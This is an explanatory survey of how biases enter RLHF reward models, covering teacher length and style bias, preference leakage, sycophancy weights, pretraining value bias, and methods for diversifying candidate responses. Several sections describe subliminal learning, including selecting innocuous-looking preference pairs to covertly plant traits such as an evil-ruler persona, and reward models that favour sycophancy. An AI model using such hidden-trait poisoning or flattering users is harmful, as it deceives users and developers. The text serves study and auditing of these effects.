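RLTHF's human labels would rarely reveal a bias shared by GPT-4o and the reward model. Almost all of the labels come from pairs with low margins, while the pairs affected by such a bias would tend to have high margins. A developer who targets suspect pairs therefore also needs some human labels from pairs that look correct.

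## How a teacher's biases enter the reward model

Suppose people choose response A over response B 75% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. If someone reverses 20% of the labels at random, A's share falls to 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25%, or 65%. The reward model then fits a gap of 0.6 but still scores A higher. Random reversals shrink every gap without changing which response scores higher, provided they affect fewer than half the labels.

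Suppose that a teacher model agrees with people about everything except length, and B is the longer response. If the teacher adds 1.5 to B's reward for its length, the gap between A's reward and B's falls from 1.1 to −0.4, and the teacher chooses A only 40% of the time. More labels make the wrong answer more certain, since B gets the majority about 97% of the time with 100 labels on pairs like this one, and practically always with 1,000.

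Developers can turn some systematic errors into random ones. A teacher that favours whichever response comes first, as simulated users often did, will favour each response in a pair equally often if the developer shuffles the order. Developers have no equivalent fix for length bias, because length is a property of the response itself.

A reward model also applies what it has learned to new prompts. If longer responses won in the training pairs, the policy can earn extra reward by writing more in response to almost any prompt. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper on attempts to remove such biases, cites earlier evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the data.

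### Length and style

Many known biases concern features that a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists response length, the number of paragraphs, bold text, and exclamation marks.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured such preferences in reward models and in language models acting as judges. The models preferred structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. If the responses were otherwise equally good, these figures would imply reward gaps of about 2.1 and 0.4. The bonus for structure would then be enough to reverse the 1.1 gap in the example above, but the bonus for verbosity would not.

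The same paper found that the biased features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with human preferences. The models therefore tended to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked.

Removing a preference for length can do harm, because some prompts need long answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made reward models less sensitive to length, one of which balanced the lengths in the training data. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. The paper also argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation towards others. For example, a policy that is no longer rewarded for extra paragraphs might add bold text instead.

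### Familiar styles and related models

Language models acting as judges tend to favour their own writing, which researchers call self-preference or egocentric bias. If a teacher labels pairs that include its own responses, the reward model can learn to reward the teacher's style.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) looked for a broader version of this in finished reward models by testing whether their scores rose or fell when a response looked more like a particular language model's typical output. This resemblance accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, but 4–16% for individual models. The families involved (Llama, Qwen and Gemma) supply many of the responses in popular preference datasets, so the paper suggests that reward models may have learned to recognise their styles. The average effect is small, and the correlation could also arise if some models wrote better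 answers.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied what happens when the model that judges a student is related to the one that produced its training data. They distinguish three kinds of relatedness:

- The same model does both jobs.
- One model inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- Both models belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

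In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had all three teachers judge the students against one another.

They summarised the results in a preference leakage score. For each student, they calculated the percentage difference between the win rate its own teacher gave it and the average of the win rates from both teachers. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The score is the average of this percentage and the corresponding one for Gemini's student.

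With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and 16.4% for the Llama and Gemini pair. With the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, the scores were 27.9% and 21.9%, respectively. If two students are equally good, a score of 23.6% means that each teacher gives its own student about 62% of the wins.

The scores for GPT-4o and Llama were close to zero (−0.1% and 1.7%), but this does not prove that those two judges were fair. The score only measures differences between the judges, so a bias that both share would not affect it.

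The other experiments used Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. Leakage decreased as the judge and the source of the data became less closely related:

| Relation between judge and data generator | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

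In the inheritance tests, a student trained on a teacher's answers wrote the training data for a second student. The teacher favoured the second student almost as strongly as the first.

In most of these results, the students imitated a teacher's answers. When the teachers only labelled pairs of responses and the students trained with DPO, the score fell to 5.2%. This setup is the closest to reward learning from synthetic labels, and the result suggests that labels transmit much less of a teacher's style than the teacher's answers do. However, the comparison changed both the training method and what the teacher supplied, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

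### Why leakage can hide a fault from evaluation

Suppose a developer uses GPT-4o to label preference pairs and later to grade the resulting policy. If GPT-4o overrates a certain tone, the policy learns that tone and GPT-4o gives it a higher score in the evaluation, so the developer sees no sign of a problem.

In the debiased DPO experiments, the correction appeared to help more when the judge was Claude Haiku, which had also supplied the target labels. A developer with only one judge could not have noticed this difference.

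Inspecting the outputs may do little to reveal a teacher's bias. When Li and colleagues asked the three teachers to identify responses from their own students, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. A small text classifier trained for the purpose distinguished the three students with 82.4% accuracy. The students' writing therefore carried clear marks of its origin, and the teachers favoured those marks when judging, even though they could not identify the source.

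The researchers then had another model rewrite the responses to remove particular features before they were judged. For GPT and Gemini, removing differences in style lowered the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting lowered it to 9.8%. Leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing and programming.

A comparison with human labels confirms that at least some of this preference is mistaken. The researchers collected pairs in which one response came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4's rate of wrongly choosing that response was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly rejecting it. Changing the prompt didn't reduce this gap (18.3 points), and asking GPT-4 to reason first reduced it only slightly (15.6). Estimating GPT-4's bias on separate examples and adjusting its scores worked best, reducing the gap to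 7.3.

Evidence from public leaderboards is much weaker. AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge, ranked three Vicuna models trained on GPT outputs an average of 1.33 places higher than a leaderboard based on human votes did. The difference could easily have other causes, since it comes from only three related models.

### Sycophancy under a constitution that forbids it

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, for instance by praising a weak poem because its author likes it. It is harder to detect than length, because the praise might be deserved. A developer can try to prevent it with written principles that tell the teacher to avoid sycophancy. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such instructions carry through to the learned reward.

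They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for Claude, which discourages sycophancy, into 329 rubric items, and used the 89 most relevant to their experiments. Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each scored responses on every one of these items. Separately, each model read the whole constitution and ranked the responses by how well they followed it.

The researchers fitted a simple reward model to each set of rankings:

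reward = w₁ × score on item 1 + w₂ × score on item 2 + ... + w₈₉ × score on item 89

They chose the weights with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to rankings. A positive weight means that responses with more of a behaviour tended to rank higher, all else being equal.

The grader scored sycophancy by removing the user's opinion from the prompt, getting a new response and checking whether the assessment changed. This avoids penalising praise that the model would have given anyway.

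Gemma's rankings produced a positive weight on sycophancy, even though Gemma was given the constitution. With the same constitution, the weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

Some of the positive weight on sycophancy could come from Gemma favouring a related quality that sycophantic responses happened to share. Many of the 89 items overlap, and the sycophancy data for this step came from only 100 pieces of writing. A policy trained on the reward would still have an incentive to be sycophantic.

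Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it. They subtracted a penalty for sycophancy and an equal penalty for contradicting users just to appear independent. They then used the new reward to choose the best response to each prompt and fine-tuned the models on those responses.

As a test, the trained models rated the same text twice, once with a user who liked it and once with a user who disliked it. As the penalty grew, the difference between the two ratings shrank substantially for all three models. It also shrank for written arguments, although the training data contained only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained even with the strongest penalty, partly because the sycophancy scores were imprecise.

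The second repair restricts the reward model's weights before fitting, so that desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The rankings still determine the size of each weight but can't reverse its direction. When the researchers refitted the model under this rule, the main results were similar. The rule allows weights of zero, though, so a developer who wants to actively discourage sycophancy may still need to add a penalty.

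### What a rubric cannot learn

Gaebler and colleagues also added a bias deliberately. In their task, a model recommended to a person one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers reversed a growing share of the preference labels that went against gender stereotypes.

Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models made more stereotypical recommendations as the bias in the labels increased. The effect extended to film recommendations, which were not in the biased data. Policies trained with the rubric-based reward changed little. The rubric includes an item for treating people differently because of their gender but none for which gender benefits, so the reward model had few ways to represent the stereotype.

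The comparison somewhat favours the rubric-based model because the neural reward models trained only on 400 biased pairs, while the rubric-based model used 200 of those pairs and unaltered rankings from the other three tasks. A rubric also blocks useful preferences as easily as harmful ones. If readers value wit and no item measures it, the reward model can learn that preference only through items that happen to correlate with wit.

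In these experiments, the reward models only picked training examples from a fixed set of responses, and the policies learned to imitate the examples picked. Reinforcement learning would optimize the reward more strongly and might produce responses that score well on the rubric without having the qualities it is meant to measure.

### Values from the base model

A fault in the reward model may come from pretraining rather than from the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each reward model scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

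They then looked at two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "capability". Communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On average, the Gemma models' ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models' top ten included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

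These reward models came from different developers and datasets, so the researchers trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and training settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the difference between them narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with different amounts of data, it took about 100,000 pairs to remove most of the difference. A reward model based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

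The original language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words before any reward training. One plausible explanation is that ordinary preference pairs contain little evidence about whether freedom matters more than love, so the reward model keeps its initial leaning.

Most of the study's tests used one-word answers, and its controlled experiments used small models. A reward model's preference for the word "freedom" may also have little effect on how a policy answers a tax question. But the controlled comparison is strong evidence that identical labels can produce reward models with different values.

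Some biases in a reward model trained on a teacher's labels can come from the base model's pretraining. The most direct way to check whether the teacher is responsible is to compare its labels with human labels on the same pairs, which requires no training. If a developer can only test reward models, they can train two base models on each of two sets of labels. A bias probably comes from the labels if it appears in both reward models trained on the same set, and from pretraining if it appears in both reward models built on the same base model. Replacing the teacher with human annotators would not remove a bias that comes from pretraining.

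### Subliminal learning

The biases described so far leave traces a reader could find, such as length, tone or praise. In subliminal learning, a teacher passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a teacher model told "You love owls" continued lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers kept only the outputs that contained nothing but numbers and fine-tuned a student on them. The student then often named the owl as its favourite animal.

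Cloud and colleagues concluded that this transfer happens only when teacher and student start from the same base model. Later studies, including one by Feng and colleagues, found weak transfer between different base models.

How strongly a student picks up a teacher's bias also depends on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats. A student whose weights could all change freely chose cats 3% of the time. The figure rose to 87% with the most restrictive form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that limits how the weights can change. With 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly under every method they tried. Restrictions that keep a model close to its starting point therefore do not protect against this effect and can strengthen it.

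These experiments used text that the teacher had written. A preference label contains far less information, at most one bit per pair. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone are enough to pass on a teacher's bias. A neutral student wrote five number lists for each prompt, and a judge from the same base model, instructed to love a certain animal, evaluated them. The researchers calculated how much the judge's instructions raised the probability of each list, then used the list with the largest increase as the preferred response and the one with the smallest as the rejected response.

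They trained one student on these pairs with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They then checked which student gave the judge's animal a higher probability on each of 50 questions about favourite animals. Without any transfer, this should be the first student on about half the questions.

| How the judge chose | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| By comparing probabilities, with and without the instructions | 82% | 96% | 52% |
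| By answering which list it preferred | 0% | 12% | 34% |

In the second row, which is closer to how teachers normally label pairs, the effect went in the wrong direction. A judge that had the instructions and was also fine-tuned to have a strong preference produced 2%, 84% and 62%. The labels clearly affected the students, but an ordinary judge did not reliably pass on its own preference.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found that a judge's preference can pass to a student model through scores alone. The students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and the reward for each list was the probability assigned to it by a judge with a favourite animal. Kim and Choi tested 48 combinations of student, judge, list type and animal pair, and the judge's preference reached the student in 17 of them, at a false-discovery rate of 5%.

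The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' answers rarely changed. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family or was a larger model. They also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The students shifted measurably in six of these twelve settings, towards the judge's preference in four and away from it in two.

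In both studies, the strongest effects came from judges that scored text by its probability. The evidence that a teacher passes on hidden traits is much weaker when it instead reads two responses and picks the more helpful one.

### Hidden traits in ordinary preference pairs

A trait can also enter through the choice of pairs, even if every label is reasonable. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start with an existing preference dataset and give a teacher an instruction such as to answer in Spanish. For each pair, they calculate

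w = [log P(chosen | prompt, instruction) − log P(rejected | prompt, instruction)] − [log P(chosen | prompt) − log P(rejected | prompt)]

The method gives a preference pair a positive score if an instruction makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. A student is then trained on the highest-scoring pairs. It answers in Spanish, even though the dataset contains no Spanish. The method also produced students that prefer particular animals or adopt the persona of an evil ruler.

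This works because small systematic effects add up over a large dataset, while random ones mostly cancel. Suppose each selected pair moves the student 0.05 units towards Spanish, too little for anyone reading that pair to notice, and 1 unit in a random direction along some unrelated scale. After 10,000 pairs, the movements towards Spanish add up to 500 units, while the random ones leave a net movement of about 100.

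Unlike most subliminal learning, the effect persists when the student has a different architecture from the teacher, so choosing a teacher from an unrelated model family is not a complete defence. It can also have a drawback, since *One Bias After Another* notes earlier evidence that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy share a base model.

Aden-Ali and colleagues selected pairs on purpose. Developers who keep only the pairs on which a teacher agrees with the existing label could in principle concentrate one of the teacher's traits by accident, but none of these experiments tested this.

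Auditors may be able to recover some hidden traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for an instruction that would explain the data. On selected preference pairs, SALVE found instructions that reflected the planted trait, including when the student model was unrelated to the teacher.

### Human labels are biased too

Human annotators also favour length and flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that a rule that prefers longer responses reproduced 57.1% of human choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 57.7% in PRISM. Gaebler and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to prefer responses that match their own views, and that optimising for such preferences can make models less truthful.

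People and models may differ only modestly in their preference for length. The human figures of about 57% are close to the 60.1% preference for verbose responses in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, although the two were measured on different pairs. In ordinary pairs, a longer response may also contain more useful information, so the 57% may partly reflect a preference for content. In PRISM-X, people and their simulated twins favoured longer conversations by about the same amount.

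The difference in style appears larger. The closest thing to a direct comparison here is the correlation of +0.36 for models and −0.12 for people. Preference leakage also has no obvious human counterpart, because human annotators do not share training data with the model they are judging.

Even if a teacher model is only as biased as the average annotator, its biases can affect the reward model more, because human labels usually come from many people. If half the annotators like bold text and half dislike it, their preferences cancel in the pooled reward, whereas a single teacher applies the same preference to every pair. Biases that most people share, such as a preference for agreement, do not cancel in human labels either.

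Correcting a teacher with human labels removes only the difference between the teacher's ratings and people's. If both overrate flattering answers by 0.5, the measured error is zero and the corrected reward still overrates them by 0.5. To remove a bias that people share with the teacher, a developer has to deliberately make the reward depart from human choices, for example with the sign constraint on sycophancy.

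## Keeping the candidate responses varied

Labels cannot reveal a disagreement between people if the candidate responses don't differ on the point they disagree about. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Suppose that a model writes these four candidates:

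- I'm so sorry. Healing takes time, so be gentle with yourself.
- I'm sorry for your loss. Grief has no timetable, so be patient with yourself.
- I'm sorry to hear that. Give yourself time to heal.
- That sounds very hard. Be kind to yourself while you grieve.

A religious annotator and a secular one might both choose the second because it is the best written. Their labels would agree, and the reward model would have no evidence that they want different things. Now suppose the candidates are these:

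- May your faith give you strength. Would prayer or a talk with your minister help?
- Grief counselling helps many people. I can explain how to find a counsellor.
- Stay close to your family now, and let them look after you.
- Take some time alone, and mourn in whatever way feels right to you.

The two annotators would probably choose differently, and would do so again on similar prompts.

The Bradley–Terry model shows why this matters. Write a person's reward for a response as q + θ·s, where q is the quality everyone agrees on, s is how religious the response is, and θ is how much this person likes that. The chance of choosing A over B is then

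sigmoid(difference in q + θ · difference in s)

If A and B are equally religious, θ has no effect and everyone has the same chance of choosing A. Now suppose A and B are equally good, and θ is 1.5 for one person and −1.5 for another. If s is 1 higher for A than for B, the first person chooses A 82% of the time and the second 18%. If s is 0.1 higher, they choose A 54% and 46% of the time, and telling the two people apart takes about 120 times as many labels.

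### What people choose and what models write

Zhang and colleagues tested how far models' responses reflect the range of human preferences. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four short responses. One was the default answer from the model Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three to represent the two ends of a scale of values and a balanced position between them.

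Most of the prompts used one of two scales that the political scientists Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as personal autonomy and tolerance. People's average choices spread widely around the balanced position within each of the five countries, but the countries looked much alike.

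The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and a GPT-4o judge placed each answer on the scales. In English, nearly every model's answers leaned secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

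The survey probably overstates how much people differ. Its main analysis leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. That leaves the average American with only five or six choices across both scales, so chance alone would spread people's scores widely. Each model's scores are averages over about 40 prompts, so they vary much less by chance, and chance cannot explain why nearly all the models lean the same way. The popularity of the default answer also suggests that many people are content with what models already write.

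### Why independent samples fall short

Developers usually sample each candidate separately. Across the models, only 15% of sets of four such samples included at least one traditional response, and 30% included at least one survival response.

Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to add variety. If four samples have a 15% chance of including at least one traditional response, and each sample has the same chance p of being traditional, then 1 − (1 − p)⁴ = 0.15 and p is about 4%. A developer would need about 40 samples for an 80% chance of getting one traditional response, and annotators rarely see more than four. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, did not reliably help either, and it varied the words more than the values.

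Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write all four candidates at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". The model conditions each response on the earlier ones, so a secular first answer makes another secular answer less likely. They call this negatively correlated sampling. The instruction doesn't mention religion or security, but the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

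Troshin and Fokkens (2025), in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, similarly found that candidates were more varied than independent samples, and of comparable quality, when a model listed them in one pass or wrote them one at a time with the earlier ones in view. FSPO also prompts the model to vary its responses, by having it answer from listed viewpoints, whereas independent sampling leaves variety to chance.

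*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) describes sampling many responses and sending annotators only a small subset of good, varied ones. This saves labelling effort, but the method can't select a reply that the model never generated, such as a religious one.

### Learning from varied candidates

To test whether the extra variety helps with learning, Zhang and colleagues built three datasets from the prompts in PRISM. The first used independent samples from Llama 3.3 70B as candidates, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3 70B. For each set of values, such as traditional values, a GPT-4o judge marked the candidate that best expressed them. They then trained two Llama models on these datasets with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement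 learning.

Models trained on either set of independent samples expressed the target value more strongly than the original models only about half the time, which is close to chance. Models trained on negatively correlated samples did so about 70–90% of the time. One model told to vary its answers was therefore far more useful than 21 models sampled independently. A likely reason is that the judge often found no difference between independent samples. The researchers broke ties at random, so many of those labels would have been noise.

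The same judge chose the labels and graded the trained models, and no people took part. This affects all three datasets equally, so the comparison between them is still informative. The experiment shows that varied candidates make a value learnable. However, each model learned only one value at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that one reward model can represent people who hold opposing values.

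Zhang and colleagues used the sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three negatively correlated responses and one default response. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes it easier to separate stable tastes from noise.

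The method still relies on a model to determine which values count as diverse. The model may omit some, or write clumsy versions of views that rarely appear in its output. An annotator who rejects a stilted religious reply may therefore be objecting to the writing rather than the religion.

### The "Artificial Hivemind"

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied sameness across a wider range of requests. They collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations, had 25 models answer 100 of them 50 times each, and measured how similar the responses' embeddings were.

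Responses from the same model to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high two answers with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated queries, but any two sensible answers to the same query will score higher than that. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and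 colleagues' study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

The best-known example is a prompt asking for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude label 2,150 responses from the original study and found the river in 90.2% of them and weaving in 3.3%. The responses are therefore even more concentrated on one idea than the original description implies, though many other images appeared occasionally.

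Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers. People, too, have compared time to a river since ancient times. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Judges on contested responses

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well models judge varied responses. They collected 31,250 human labels, with 25 people judging each response or pair, and compared the average judgement with scores from language models, six leading reward models and four language-model judges. The scores correlated substantially less with human judgement on responses that people rated about equally good, and on those where people disagreed most.

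Some of this drop would occur even with an excellent judge, because chance variation in the average of 25 ratings can change the order of responses when the true differences between them are small. The result still matters for synthetic labels, because varied candidates produce more pairs that people disagree on. A developer who adds variety but keeps the same teacher model may therefore get less reliable labels. If human labels are limited, the pairs that people disagree on are a good use for them.

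### Mixing several teachers

Developers often draw responses from several models to increase variety. UltraFeedback used 17. Jiang and colleagues warn that this may achieve little if the models share training data and methods. In their data, however, mixing does seem to help somewhat, since responses from different models were generally less alike than responses from the same one. The least similar pairs of models had an average similarity of 0.71, about the level that Schaeffer and colleagues found for different ideas.

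Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*. They had 18 open models each give 50 answers to open-ended questions and measured "diversity coverage", the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for the number of answers given. Suppose four goldfish poems score 8, 7, 7 and 6 out of 10, and the second repeats the first. The coverage is (8 + 7 + 6)/40, or 52.5%.

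| Source of the 50 answers | Questions from real chats | Curated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 23.8% | 47.0% |
| Two best models, 25 answers each | 25.6% | 45.6% |
| Random model for each question | 18.1% | 37.5% |
| Best model for each question | 33.0% | 59.6% |

Pooling the two best models made little difference. Choosing the best model for each question helped much more, but this requires knowing all 18 results in advance, and the highest of 18 scores will be partly due to luck. A program trained to predict the best model from the question reached 26.3% on the real chats, compared with 23.8% for the best single model.

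Mixing teachers is therefore a good way to vary style and, to a lesser extent, ideas. It works poorly for values, since PRISM's 21 models lacked the variation in values that one model produced when asked for it. A developer could combine the two approaches by asking several models for responses that express different values.

### Choosing rare good responses over common poor ones

Preference training can make a policy's responses less varied, which narrows the candidates for the next round of pairs. The usual objective weights each response by exp(r/β), so when β is 0.1, a response that scores 0.2 higher than another has its likelihood relative to the other multiplied by e², or about 7.4. If two responses have equal rewards, the one that the starting model favoured remains more likely.

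Preference labels can also reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators tend to prefer text that a base model finds more probable, even when the responses are equally correct. Collecting more labels would not remove this bias towards typical answers. The paper also finds that some models fine-tuned on example responses became too varied, so a loss of variety is not inevitable.

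Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, try to preserve variety by changing which pairs the policy trains on. Their method, DivPO, works in four steps:

1. The policy writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Responses close to the highest score form a good group, and those close to the lowest form a poor group. A setting ρ determines how close, as a percentage of the range of scores.
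3. The rarest response in the good group becomes the preferred one, and the most common response in the poor group becomes the rejected one.
4. The policy trains on the pair with ordinary DPO.

Rarity can be measured by how improbable a response is under the policy, by how unusual its words are, or by asking a language model to pick the most different response. Suppose the policy writes six poems about goldfish and ρ is 25%. Their scores range from 2 to 10, so the good group contains poems scoring 8 or higher and the poor group contains those scoring 4 or lower.

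| Poem | Score | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Rhymes about new joys | 10 | Common |
| Rhymes about a sunny bowl | 9 | Common |
| Unrhymed joke about memory | 8.5 | Rare |
| Rhymes that forget the goldfish | 4 | Common |
| Unrhymed, stops mid-line | 3 | Rare |
| Gibberish | 2 | Rare |

A method that pairs the best response with the worst would choose the response about new joys and reject the gibberish. DivPO chooses the joke about memory and rejects the rhymes that leave out the goldfish. At ρ = 0, both methods select the same pair.

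In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B for 10,000 random characters, each with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. Averaged across the three attributes, the number of different answers was 24.1% of the number of valid outputs. Training with DPO on fresh samples lowered this to 8.5%, while DivPO raised it to 54.1% with about the same quality score.

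When the models listed five words for a story with a given title, DivPO with ρ = 30% produced 74.6% more variety than DPO, while quality fell by 6.4%. The effect was smaller for whole stories built from those words. With the same setting, sets of 16 DivPO stories averaged 814 different words, compared with 708 for DPO and 766 for the original model. The DivPO stories scored slightly lower on quality than the original model's.

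A reward model supplied all these quality scores, and in the story experiments the same model also selected the training pairs. No people judged whether the unusual responses were good. Names and word counts are also weak evidence of whether the responses express different values.

DivPO pairs are unsuitable for training a separate reward model of human preferences. The preferred response is chosen partly because it is rare, so the reward model would learn to reward rarity as if people preferred it. DivPO is better used to train a policy that writes more varied candidates, which people or teacher models can then label as usual.

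### A stronger method from 2026

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, which trains one policy to answer differently under six numbered roles. The instruction is only "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on, and the policy learns during reinforcement learning what each role should do.

Each response earns a reward for quality and, if it is good enough, another for its distance from the most similar of the other five responses:

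distance reward = (1 − similarity to the closest response) / 2

If the closest response has a similarity of 0.7, the reward is 0.15. Because the reward depends on the closest response rather than the average, a single outlier can't raise the reward for five near-copies. The quality threshold comes from five answers by the original model to the same prompt. Penalties discourage the policy from seeming different by switching languages or writing at great length. Without a role in the prompt, the model gives a single ordinary answer.

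The researchers trained Qwen3 8B this way and compared it with their strongest DivPO model. The MoDA model's average embedding distance was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the DivPO model, and its accuracy on general tests was 7 points higher. When prompted 100 times to name a shade of blue, the MoDA model gave 40 different answers, while the original model gave 18.

The comparison of distances gives MoDA an advantage, because MoDA trains directly on embedding distance and uses different role prompts when tested. The count of blues is more convincing evidence of variety, but the reward doesn't require the six roles to differ in ways that matter to people. They could offer six story plots that all express the same values.

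### How to measure variety

*Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that when a search program will choose between responses, they should make different trade-offs between qualities people care about, not just differ in wording or meaning. In a preference pair, for example, one explanation might trade brevity for detail, or warmth for directness. Some common measures of variety detect these differences better than others.

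Word counts are easy to compute, but a model can raise them by expressing one idea with more synonyms. Embedding distance accounts for some paraphrases, but it also varies with style and length. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the number of independent directions in which the embeddings varied rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, which would be 4 if four ideas were equally common, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could be due to chance.

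Counting distinct answers comes closer to counting ideas, but it requires judging whether two answers are the same. The classifier that Liu and colleagues used for this agreed with human labels 79% of the time on one test set and 88% on another. A count also gives every difference the same weight, so a second rhyming poem about a happy goldfish may add as much to the total as the first unrhymed one.

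Coverage of views, which Zhang and colleagues used, is the measure here most relevant to reward diversity. It requires a list of views drawn up in advance and a judge to recognise them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, and it was right 80–91% of the time on responses with known values. The measure misses any view not on the list. For example, a set of responses could include both religious and secular replies and still offer nothing to someone who copes with grief through humour.

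A developer can check this more directly by having at least ten people judge the same candidates on a range of prompts and seeing whether each person's choices follow a pattern. If some annotators consistently choose religious replies, the candidates differ in a way that matters to them. If annotators' choices on one prompt don't help predict their choices on the next, the candidates may differ mainly in wording.

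## Keeping disagreement between people in the reward

Even when responses vary enough for people to disagree about them, labelling and training can erase the disagreement. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a rhyming poem and 40% prefer an unrhymed one. If a developer asks a randomly chosen person about each of many such pairs, the rhyming poem wins about 60% of the labels, and the reward model learns to score it log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, higher. If a teacher model that always returns the majority view labels the pairs instead, the rhyming poem wins every label, and the reward model gets no evidence that anyone prefers the unrhymed one.

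Even with the correct reward gap, policy training can nearly eliminate the response the minority prefers. It multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight of the drift penalty. With a gap of 0.41 and a β of 0.1, that is a factor of about 58, so a policy that started with equal odds ends up writing A about 98% of the time.

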